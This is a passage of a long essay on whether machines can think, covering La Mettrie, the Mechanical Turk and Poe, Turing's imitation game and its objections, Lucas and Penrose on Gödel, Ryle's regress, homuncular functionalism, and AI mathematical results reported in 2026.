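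La Mettrie's evidence from illness and opium does not strictly prove that the soul is nothing but the body, but it makes a separate soul seem unnecessary, much as Descartes's mechanisms had done for the souls of animals. A dualist can reply that the soul uses the brain as a musician uses a violin, so damage to the violin spoils the music without harming the musician. This works fairly well for the patient who has lost the feeling in his leg, but badly for opium, which changes what a person wants, because a damaged violin does not make the violinist want to play something else. If the body can alter judgement and desire as well as sensation and movement, it is hard to say what is left for the soul to do by itself.

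La Mettrie also had evidence against the claim that matter is passive. A frog's heart, removed and placed on a warm plate, goes on beating for an hour or more. A muscle detached from the body still contracts when pricked. If a polyp, a small freshwater animal, is cut into pieces, each piece grows into a complete polyp. He concluded that living matter contains its own source of movement, and he called the human body a machine that winds its own springs.

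None of this explains how the pushing parts in Leibniz's mill could produce a thought, and La Mettrie admitted that he didn't know. He was content to treat thought as a property of organised matter, like electricity, and he complained that Leibniz's followers had turned matter into spirit when they should have turned the soul into matter. His position was defensible, since people often have good evidence that one thing depends on another long before they can say how. But he had no theory of how thinking works, only a well-supported claim about what it depends on.

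### The chess player with a person inside

Audiences in Europe and America could watch a machine that appeared to think, while philosophers argued over imaginary ones. In 1769 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen told the Empress Maria Theresa that he could build something more surprising than the experiments they were watching. He produced his chess automaton six months later, according to the Edgar Allan Poe Society of Baltimore. A figure in Turkish dress sat at a large box with a chessboard on top, moved the pieces with its left hand, and usually won. Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path* lists Benjamin Franklin among the people it beat.

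The machine was a fraud, with a strong chess player hidden in the box. Before each game, the exhibitor opened the doors one after another and held a candle behind the machinery, so that the audience believed they had seen right through it. According to American Heritage, the player stayed out of sight by moving past sliding partitions and shifting the machinery. The player was a real homunculus with all the abilities the machine appeared to have, so finding a person inside explained the show without explaining how anyone plays chess.

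Edgar Allan Poe saw the automaton in Richmond, Virginia, where its later owner, Johann Maelzel, was exhibiting it. In his essay "Maelzel's Chess-Player", published in the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836, Poe correctly concluded that someone was inside. The essay, which is on Project Gutenberg, has seventeen numbered observations, the best of which are about this particular machine and the people who travelled with it.

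Maelzel's assistant, Schlumberger, seemed to have no job except packing and unpacking. Nobody ever saw him while the automaton was playing, though he was often about just before and after. When he fell ill on an earlier visit to Richmond, Maelzel gave no performances until he recovered. People had noticed the same about an Italian in Kempelen's party. Poe also studied the order in which Maelzel opened the doors. The order varied a little, but never in a way that would have exposed a person moving from one compartment to another. The box was larger than it looked, at three and a half feet long and two and a half feet high.

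Poe also describes something close to an experiment. About two seconds before the arm moved, the cloth over the figure's left shoulder stirred. If the opponent took back a move at that moment, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had his back turned and had not yet changed the automaton's board. If Poe reported this accurately, something other than Maelzel was keeping track of the opponent's moves.

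He was wrong about some of the details. He thought the player sat up inside the figure and looked out through gauze in its chest, but the player stayed in the box and followed the game using magnets under the board. These mistakes hardly affect his case, because each of his better observations would be surprising if the box held only machinery and expected if it held a person.

Poe claimed to know before looking that the chess automaton was "regulated by mind, and by nothing else". He argued this by comparing it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, in a passage that History of Information reprints. Each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so a machine can go through the steps in order, but no chess move follows necessarily from another, and the opponent may do anything. Poe concluded that no mere machine could play chess. An earlier pamphlet, *An Attempt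 to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player of Mr. De Kempelen*, available on Project Gutenberg, relies on the same premise, that a machine cannot vary its operations to suit a changing game.

The premise rests on confusing a fixed rule with a fixed series of moves. A machine can follow one unchanging rule that gives a move for whatever position is on the board, so the course of the game need not be known in advance. A calculating machine already works this way, since it adds whatever numbers the user enters. Descartes made a similar mistake when he assumed that a machine would need a separate part for each action. The objection Turing later took from Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, contains a trace of the same mistake.

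Poe's third observation rests on another false premise about machines. The automaton sometimes lost, and Poe argued that a true machine would always win, because a machine that wins every game is no harder in principle to build than one that wins a single game. But a machine can follow a poor rule without error and lose, as the chess programs of the 1950s regularly did. A rule that never lost would have to account for an enormous number of possible continuations, so a machine that followed it would be much harder to build. It is also odd that Poe held both that no machine could play chess and that any machine that did would be unbeatable.

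Babbage had played the automaton himself and, according to the Library of America (2018), lost both games. He too was sure it was a hoax, but it made him wonder whether a real chess machine was possible. In his autobiography of 1864 he still expected machines to play games of skill, and late in life he sketched one for noughts and crosses. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, with no person hidden inside.

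## Turing, 1950: the imitation game and the objections he answered

Poe watched the chess automaton's box and the people who travelled with it, and worked out that there was a person inside. In 1950 the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which the judge would have only typed answers to go by, without seeing the machine or its owners.

Turing thought that "Can machines think?" was a bad question. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he pointed out that answering it requires definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions came from ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd. So he replaced it with a question about a party game, which people could answer by playing the game.

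### The game and the forecast

A man, a woman and an interrogator play the imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out from their typed answers which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. If asked about the length of his hair, the man may describe a woman's haircut.

Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. This version is what people now usually mean by the Turing test.

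Typed answers separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin, and he didn't want to penalise it for doing badly in beauty competitions. The questions could still cover almost anything. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the answer to a sum, and a chess move. The witness declines to write the sonnet. Asked to add 34,957 to 70,764, it takes thirty seconds to answer 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing doesn't remark on the error, but he says later that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

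A machine that thought in its own way, and did not hide it, might lose the imitation game. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Losing therefore proves little, and only success is informative. On Newman's reading, the reverse is true of Descartes's tests.

In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001) reads Turing as making a point about evidence. On this reading, if nobody can tell the machine from the person, nobody has grounds for saying that one thinks and the other doesn't, and anyone who claims to have a better method must say what it is. Harnad says that Turing didn't prove that a successful machine must think, but that he did show more than that a machine could trick us.

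Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. The machine would therefore have to fool about three interrogators in ten, whereas random guessing would be wrong half the time. These figures are a prediction, but people who have since played the game with real machines have often treated them as a pass mark. Harnad thinks a proper test would last a lifetime rather than five minutes.

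Turing also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. According to Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper, Turing's friend Robin Gandy said that Turing meant the paper less as philosophy than as propaganda, to make people take computers seriously.

### One machine that does the work of many

Turing allowed only digital computers in the game. He compared them to a human computer, a clerk who calculates by following a book of rules and may not depart from it. The machine has a store, which corresponds to the clerk's paper and rule book. It also has a unit that carries out single operations, such as adding two numbers, and a control that takes the instructions in order.

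Some instructions send the control back to an earlier instruction, or depend on what is in the store, so the machine can reuse the same few instructions. Turing compares this to a mother who wants her son Tommy to ask at the cobbler's every morning whether her shoes are ready. She can tell him each day, or she can put up a notice in the hall that he reads whenever he leaves for school and destroys when he comes home with the shoes.

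He argued from this that one computer can do the work of many machines. His example is a wheel that clicks round through three positions, one a second, unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the positions. A short table describes the whole machine by giving, for each position of the wheel and the lever, the wheel's next position and whether the lamp is on. A computer can predict what the wheel will do by storing the table and the current position, looking up the next one, and reporting whether the lamp would be on. Turing called a computer universal because, with enough storage and speed, it can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states.

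A universal computer therefore doesn't need the special-purpose parts that Descartes thought every machine must have. It doesn't need a separate instruction for each situation either. The Manchester computer that Turing used could be in about 10<sup>50,000</sup> states, far more than the 10<sup>18</sup> remarks an inventor might have to prepare for, and nobody had built a separate part for each state.

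Universality doesn't show that any single program could cope with all the affairs of life. Turing estimated that writing a program for the game by hand would take about sixty people fifty years, so he looked for a quicker method. He proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments and partly through orders in a simple language. He had taught one such "child machine" a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Engineers later made language models in a broadly similar way, by writing a fairly short program and training it for a very long time.

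### Jefferson and the sonnet

Turing answered nine objections. Five need only a mention: that thinking belongs to an immortal soul; that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful; that no machine could do some particular thing, such as enjoy strawberries and cream; that the nervous system does not work in discrete steps; and that people may have telepathy, for which Turing thought the statistical evidence was overwhelming.

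The objection from consciousness came from a 1949 lecture by the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused.

Turing replied that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. This is solipsism, and people avoid it by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination in which the examiner asks a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be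 compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept this up "an easy contrivance".

The examination gives good reason to doubt that the words came by chance or from a recording, although Ned Block later imagined a machine that could pass by retrieving stored replies. Passing does not show whether the machine feels anything. Turing's dilemma is also incomplete, because Jefferson can reject solipsism without accepting that the machine thinks. Other people have brains like his, so their conversation is not his only evidence that they have minds. Harnad makes a similar point when he sets aside doubts about his neighbour's mind and argues that the uncertainty becomes real as we move to other mammals, invertebrates and machines.

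Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve that mystery before answering his question. He was right, because his question was about the imitation game. For the same reason, a machine's success in the game leaves Jefferson's question open.

### Lovelace and the mathematics of 2026

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Babbage designed but never finished. She said it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

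Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had only described what the evidence of her time supported. He added that the Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any later digital machine that did originate things. He answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from something they were taught. He also said that machines often surprised him.

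A machine's ability to surprise people is weak evidence that it can originate anything, since a broken clock can also surprise its owner. Turing's much stronger argument is that people wrongly assume that someone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once, so they see no merit in working the consequences out. A person can give a machine rules and a problem to solve with them without having any idea of the answer. With a learning machine, even the rules are obscure, because its teacher will often know very little about what goes on inside it.

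The mathematical results of 2026 are far stronger evidence than Turing had. In January, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI models could solve problems at about contest level. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The same month, Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reported that an amateur, Liam Price, had obtained the solution to another Erdős problem by giving a model only the problem statement.

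A result from August fits Lovelace's description even less well. Jarred Sumner, who works at the AI company Anthropic and is not a mathematician, asked a research version of its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 says that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. The points where it equals zero govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and for a day and a half it coordinated about sixty copies of itself while he sent messages such as "keep going". It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the important points are on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6 per cent. Sumner had not asked for this result and couldn't have told Claude how to get it.

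On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to at least 372 open problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 to its agents. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reproduces part of the prompt, which ordered the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open", but gave no method for doing so. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers ten results from the summer, that people helped prepare the manuscripts but that its system produced the mathematical arguments.

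On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* explains that, instead of an ordinary paper, he published 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and Claude proposed and developed arguments. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he does not yet understand all of the proof. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician James Maynard notes that no human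 yet does.

If knowing how to order a machine to do something means knowing the steps, Lovelace's claim is false of these machines, because nobody yet understands the steps they follow. The claim is true if it means only that people built the machine, trained it and gave it a problem, but then it is nearly as true of a student.

A defender of Lovelace could say, with some justification, that the models only recombine what people had already found. Claude's August result draws heavily on earlier papers, and OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis uses many ideas that people had toyed with, according to the mathematician Jonathan Keating in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). But Keating adds that perhaps nobody had had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them, and his first impression of the November proof was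 that it was completely different.

Sheer effort may also deserve some of the credit. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports the mathematician Timothy Gowers's view that several ways of searching for an example reward broad knowledge and enormous numbers of attempts. This helps to explain the May result, where one counterexample was enough, but it explains the Riemann proof less well, because no number of examples could have proved that result. In all these cases people still chose the problem, or at least the starting point, but that is a much smaller contribution than Lovelace had in mind.

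### Rules of conduct and the skins of an onion

Another objection starts from the fact that no set of rules tells people what to do in every situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but those rules don't tell him what to do if both come on together. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every such case, but he did not agree that people therefore cannot be machines. As he set out the argument, a man with a complete set of rules of conduct would be no better than a machine, there are no such rules, and so men are not machines. This is invalid because the first premise leaves open whether a man without such rules could also be a machine. Similarly, a whale would be a mammal if it were a dog, but the fact that it is not a dog doesn't show that it is not a mammal.

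Turing thought the objection confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions people can know and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights." Laws of behaviour are laws of nature that apply to the body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak." Something can be a machine if it is governed only by laws of behaviour. He argued that nobody could show that people are not governed by such laws, because we find them by observation and can never say that we have searched enough. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from those it had already given.

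Turing's distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour also matters for homunculus arguments. Someone has to read a rule of conduct, such as a rule of chess, in order to follow it, whereas a man squeaks when pinched without consulting any rule. Turing describes a computer's instructions as rules, and he gives the control the duty of seeing that the machine obeys them, as if it were a foreman. But he adds that the control is built so that this necessarily happens, which means the machine doesn't need a foreman.

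Near the end of the paper, Turing compares the mind to an onion. When we can explain some operation of the mind mechanically, we say that it isn't the real mind, only a skin to strip off. Under it we find another skin, and so on. Turing asks whether we ever reach the real mind this way or only a last skin with nothing in it, in which case the whole mind is mechanical.

Someone who dismisses each ability once a machine has it, first arithmetic, then chess, then proving theorems, assumes that the real mind is further in. If the thing at the centre can do everything the person can do, it is a homunculus and explains nothing. If it can do less, the dismissed abilities were part of thinking, and it was a mistake to dismiss them. Finding nothing at the centre would not show that there was no mind, because a mind could consist of its layers, as an onion does.

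Turing called the onion comparison a recitation "tending to produce belief" and did not claim that it proved anything. It doesn't show whether stripping away each layer we can explain mechanically eventually reveals a "real" mind or leaves nothing. It also covers only mental operations, so Jefferson could accept a mechanical explanation of every one and still ask whether anything in the mechanism feels grief.

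### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

The mathematical objection relies on proofs that no machine can do certain things, including one that Turing published in 1937. For any given computer, even one with unlimited storage, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer, such as whether a machine of a certain description would ever answer "Yes" to anything. Some people concluded that the human intellect is superior because it has no such limit. Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He also thought that outdoing one machine was a petty triumph, since some other machine might answer the same question.

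In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to turn the objection into a proof that minds are not machines. He used a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel had published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms that a machine could list and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any formal system S that can prove the basic facts of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G, that amounts to "S does not prove G".

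1. Suppose that S proves G. Checking a proof is routine calculation, so S can also prove that this proof exists. But that is the denial of G, so S is inconsistent.
2. Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove G.
3. That is just what G amounts to. Therefore, if S is consistent, G is true.

Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency, follows from the first. S can prove that if S is consistent, then G is true. If S could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out for a consistent S.

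Lucas argued that the statements a machine can produce as true correspond to the theorems of some formal system. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence, G, but a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. Lucas concluded that the person's mind is not that machine, nor any other machine that anyone proposes.

Lucas's argument was a fair answer to Turing's remark about petty triumphs. Lucas wanted to show that minds are different from machines, not better, and one difference is enough, so he did not need to beat all machines at once. If his opponent adds G to the machine's axioms, the result is a new machine with a G of its own. Even a machine with a rule for adding every G in the series has a further one that it cannot prove.

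### Where the argument needs consistency

Gödel's reasoning shows that if S is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To go further than the machine, a person has to know that S is consistent. Mathematicians may have good grounds for thinking so when S is a small and familiar system. But the opponent claims that S describes the person's own reasoning, so the person would have to know that all of it is consistent.

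This is the standard reply, and Lucas had already heard versions of it from the logician Hartley Rogers and the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If people cannot establish their own consistency, they are in the same position as the machine. If they are inconsistent, the theorem does not apply to them, because in ordinary logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, including G.

Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which we drop when we notice them. We don't go on to assert anything at all, as an inconsistent system would. He also thought that we must assume we are consistent in order to think at all. These are reasons to be confident that we are consistent, but they aren't enough for us to know it. Lucas mentions informal set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to contain a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose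 Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that we might have to assume we are consistent and still be wrong.

Others attacked the claim that a person could always find the right G. In 1967, Paul Benacerraf pointed out that constructing G takes a detailed understanding of the system, and that the system behind a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas said that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him.

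In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. Whiteley called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and applied it to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but if he doesn't assert it, it is a truth that other people can assert and he cannot. Few would conclude from this that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacked.

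In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas did. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's theorem, and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows a summary by the philosopher David Chalmers.

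1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove it.
5. But on the supposition in step 1, F′ can prove whatever I can work out in this way. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

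Penrose infers F's soundness from his own, so he does not have to inspect F and judge whether it is consistent, as Lucas seems to. But his argument then depends entirely on step 2, and Chalmers argues that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought the history of mathematics contradicted this claim. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody exposed the error until 1890. Penrose replied that he meant only what mathematicians hold to be unassailably true, and that they can correct their other mistakes. McDermott found this too vague, and Kempe's proof presumably seemed unassailable to its readers until the error was exposed.

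Penrose then inferred that consciousness depends on quantum processes, which he located in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Chalmers did not think this helped, because it is no clearer why quantum processes should produce experience than why computation should.

### Why the proofs of 2026 do not answer Lucas

Lucas allowed in 1961 that machines might one day outdo people at any particular task. He claimed only that for each machine there is at least one truth that it cannot prove but a mind can see. A list of solved problems, however long, does not contradict this. Adding the Riemann hypothesis to the list would not help, because a proof that Lean accepted would show that the hypothesis can be derived in Lean's formal system, and Lucas's claim is about truths that a system cannot derive.

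Language models contradict themselves, which a consistent system would not do, but this makes no difference to the argument from Gödel's theorem. Lucas anticipated a "fallible but self-correcting machine" and held that the theorem would apply to it once it had removed its errors. But he described people in much the same way, and nobody knows which formal system, if any, describes the corrected output of either people or such machines.

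Researchers can accept such limits on machines without exempting people from them. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) discusses AI in the light of Gödel's results but explicitly does not try to separate AI from human reasoning. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the usual system of arithmetic can verify its own consistency if we define consistency differently from Gödel's formula. If this is right, a machine can have some of the self-knowledge that Lucas reserved for minds, though Lucas could still reply that the system cannot prove Gödel's formula.

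No achievement by a machine could have refuted Lucas, because of how he used the word "machine". Turing had suggested that a mind might be like an atomic pile, which behaves quite differently above a critical size. Lucas replied that a very complicated system might come to have a mind of its own, and might even answer the Gödel question correctly, but that it would then no longer count as a machine. In his view, people would have found a way to create minds besides having children. Most people who ask whether a machine can think would take such a system to show that one can.

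## Ryle's regress and the answer from computer programs, 1949 to 2018

Turing's rules of conduct are instructions that people must know before they can act on them. A year before Turing's paper, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that intelligent action cannot always begin with a rule. He was attacking a view of the mind that he traced mainly to Descartes and mocked as "the Ghost in the Machine". On that view, a visible action is clever or careful because a hidden act of thinking comes before it.

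### Ryle's regress

Ryle used the name "intellectualist legend" for the belief that acting intelligently means first considering a suitable rule and then applying it. If the legend were true, a chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook, and a chess player would have to run through the relevant tactics before every good move. Ryle agreed that people often plan before they act, but he denied that they always have to. His main argument was a regress.

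1. An act is intelligent only if the agent has first considered a suitable rule, and has considered it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself an act, which people can do well or badly.
3. So to consider the rule intelligently, the agent must first have considered another rule, about how to consider rules, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of acts before starting to do something.
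5. So if step 1 were true, nobody could ever act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so Ryle rejected step 1. His regress is a series of hidden acts rather than little men, but it is vicious for the same reason as the regress of inner viewers.

The agent would need extra rules both for choosing a rule and for applying it. A man about to rescue someone from drowning knows thousands of maxims, and it would be silly of him to recall a cooking recipe. If he needs a rule for deciding which maxim is relevant, he also needs one for deciding which rule of relevance to use. He would need further rules to apply the maxim, since no general rule covers every detail of a situation. A soldier can accept everything Clausewitz wrote about strategy and still be a poor general.

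Ryle added that people do many things intelligently without being able to state any rules for them. A witty person can make good jokes but has no recipe for them. People also reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning.

On Ryle's account, someone who acts intelligently does one thing in a certain manner. Skilled people apply standards to what they do, since they notice and correct their lapses and learn from other people's examples. A clock can keep good time and a trained seal can perform its tricks perfectly without applying any standard. This account describes skill well but doesn't explain how anyone manages it. Dennett points out in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* that Ryle asked what people do, not how their brains make it possible.

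The regress does not rule out every theory in which the brain uses rules. Step 2 is true when people consider a rule deliberately and with some effort. If something in the brain could select and apply rules by a process that was neither intelligent nor stupid, the series would stop there. Believers in the legend could not give this answer, because they thought an act gets its intelligence from an earlier intelligent act. But anyone who thinks intelligence can come from steps that are not themselves intelligent can give it, and computer programs soon provided examples.

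### Dreyfus and the rules in programs

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar regress to argue against artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI programs of the time worked from facts and rules that programmers had written down. A rule such as "if the telephone rings, answer it" doesn't hold in every situation, for instance in someone else's house, so the program has to recognise what situation it is in. As with the frame problem, each rule for picking out what is relevant needs another rule.

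Dreyfus knew that a programmer can stop this regress by giving the computer basic rules that it applies mechanically to definite inputs. This works for chess, where only the positions of the pieces matter and each position is definite. He argued that everyday life does not come divided into definite inputs. His regress is therefore a reason to expect such programs to fail outside narrow tasks, as they mostly did, rather than a proof that they can't run.

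Ryle's regress applies differently to neural networks that learn from examples. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between a network's units until it can tell dogs from cats with mostly correct answers. Nobody gives it rules for doing this, so it has no written rule to consult and needs no further rule for choosing or applying one. The computer that runs the network does follow instructions, but these are instructions to multiply and add, and they are the same for a dog as for a cat.

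Dreyfus saw the difference, and in 1988 he and his brother Stuart treated networks as a separate approach. Their main doubt was whether a network would generalise from its examples in ways people find sensible. This was reasonable, but it is a doubt about what training can achieve, and language models have since removed much of it.

Many of these models now write out a plan before they answer, which looks like the intellectualist legend put into practice. Ryle's argument still applies to the plan. A good plan can't always depend on an earlier written plan, so at some point the trained connections have to produce sensible words without any written preparation.

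### Homunculi with less and less to do

The psychologist Fred Attneave defended inner agents in his 1961 paper "In Defense of Homunculi". Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, quotes its central passages to attack them. Attneave held that a regress arises "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". If other processes have already found the edges in an image and judged the distances, the homunculus has less left to do than the whole person. It can even contain another homunculus, provided that each one does some work that the next one in does not. Because the number of jobs is limited, the series must end.

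In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), Jerry Fodor gave a deliberately comic example in which people tie their shoes because a little man in the head follows a book of instructions. Fodor answered the obvious objection, that the little man explains nothing, by saying that he was never supposed to and that the explanation lay in the instructions. The little man is a "representative pro tem" for whatever mechanisms apply the instructions, and by mentioning him we admit that nobody yet knows what those mechanisms are.

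Fodor used a version of Ryle's regress himself. He argued that if the instructions for speaking Latin well were separate from the instructions for speaking Latin, there would have to be more instructions for doing that well. He concluded, much as Ryle had, that someone who speaks Latin well is doing the same thing as someone who speaks it badly, only better. So a theorist can accept the regress argument and still explain abilities by stored instructions, as long as something simpler than a reader carries them out.

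Dennett, in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975), insisted that psychology must not explain intelligence "in terms of intelligence", for example by imagining clever homunculi at the controls of the nervous system. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he found a way to avoid this in how people wrote AI programs. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) reprints the passage. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. These are homunculi because the programmer describes them as if they were people. The programmer then divides each one into smaller, less clever homunculi. Those at the bottom only add, subtract, or pick the larger of two numbers, so a machine can replace them.

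Dennett added that if the program works, we can be certain no homunculi are left in the theory. This is a strong argument because a computer has no clever parts, so if it answers the questions, simple parts are enough to answer them.

The philosopher William Lycan named this approach homuncular functionalism. In a passage Figdor quotes, Lycan says a theory should explain an intelligent activity as the work of a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person. Figdor finds three conditions in these philosophers' writings.

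1. Each part's task is different from the ability it helps to explain.
2. Each part's task is simpler than that ability.
3. The theorist keeps dividing the tasks until those that remain need no intelligence.

Condition 3 stops the regress. Condition 2 would not do so by itself, because a series can shrink forever without reaching zero, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on does.

### A judge made of switches

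Suppose a judge has to pick the largest of eight numbers: 6, 11, 3, 9, 14, 2, 13 and 7. Seven clerks can replace the judge if each compares two numbers and passes on the larger, as in a knockout tournament. The first four clerks pass on 11, 9, 14 and 13. The next two pass on 11 and 14, and the last passes on 14. None of the clerks knows that there are eight numbers or that anyone wants the largest.

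Each clerk still has to understand which of two numbers is larger, so the next step is to divide that job too. In four binary digits, or bits, 14 is 1110 and 13 is 1101. A team of simpler clerks can compare them one bit at a time from the left. The first two pairs of bits are equal. In the third pair, 14 has a 1 and 13 has a 0, so 14 is larger and the last pair doesn't matter. A clerk who compares two bits needs to know only this table.

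| First bit | Second bit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Equal |
| 0 | 1 | Second is larger |
| 1 | 0 | First is larger |
| 1 | 1 | Equal |

Logic gates can replace these clerks. A high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. A NOT gate turns high into low and low into high, and an AND gate gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. Two switches in a row on a single wire make a simple AND gate, because current flows only when both are closed. The first of two bits is larger exactly when it is 1 and the second is 0, so one NOT gate and one AND gate can detect this. More gates combine the results from the four pairs of bits and pass the larger number to the next comparison. Nobody has to supervise, because the wiring determines where each result goes.

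This explains completely how the machine picks the largest number. Anyone who follows the steps can see that the machine will be right for any eight numbers from 0 to 15, without trying all of the more than four billion possible lists. None of the parts in the explanation can do what the judge did.

It does not explain why the voltages count as numbers. Suppose someone reads a high voltage as 0 and a low voltage as 1. The same eight inputs are now 9, 4, 12, 6, 1, 13, 2 and 8, and the machine's answer is 1. With the same wiring, the machine now picks the *smallest* number. John Searle later argued from facts like this that even the lowest level of a computer needs an observer.

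A partial answer is that what a circuit is connected to can favour one reading over another. If the eight inputs came from light sensors and the output turned a solar panel towards the winner, there would be good reason to say that 1110 stood for a brighter light than 1101. But the gates would work the same way without the sensors, so the division into simpler tasks doesn't give the voltages their meaning.

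The example is also easy, because everyone knows exactly what the judge has to do. Nobody could say in the same detail what it takes to understand a question in English, and programmers who tried to divide up that job by hand made little progress. Language models do answer questions in English, so by Dennett's argument simple parts are enough for that. But they learned to do it through training, so their success doesn't mean anyone knows what tasks lie between the whole model and its multiplications. Researchers look for those tasks in the circuits they find inside the models.

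### An executive that learns what to remember

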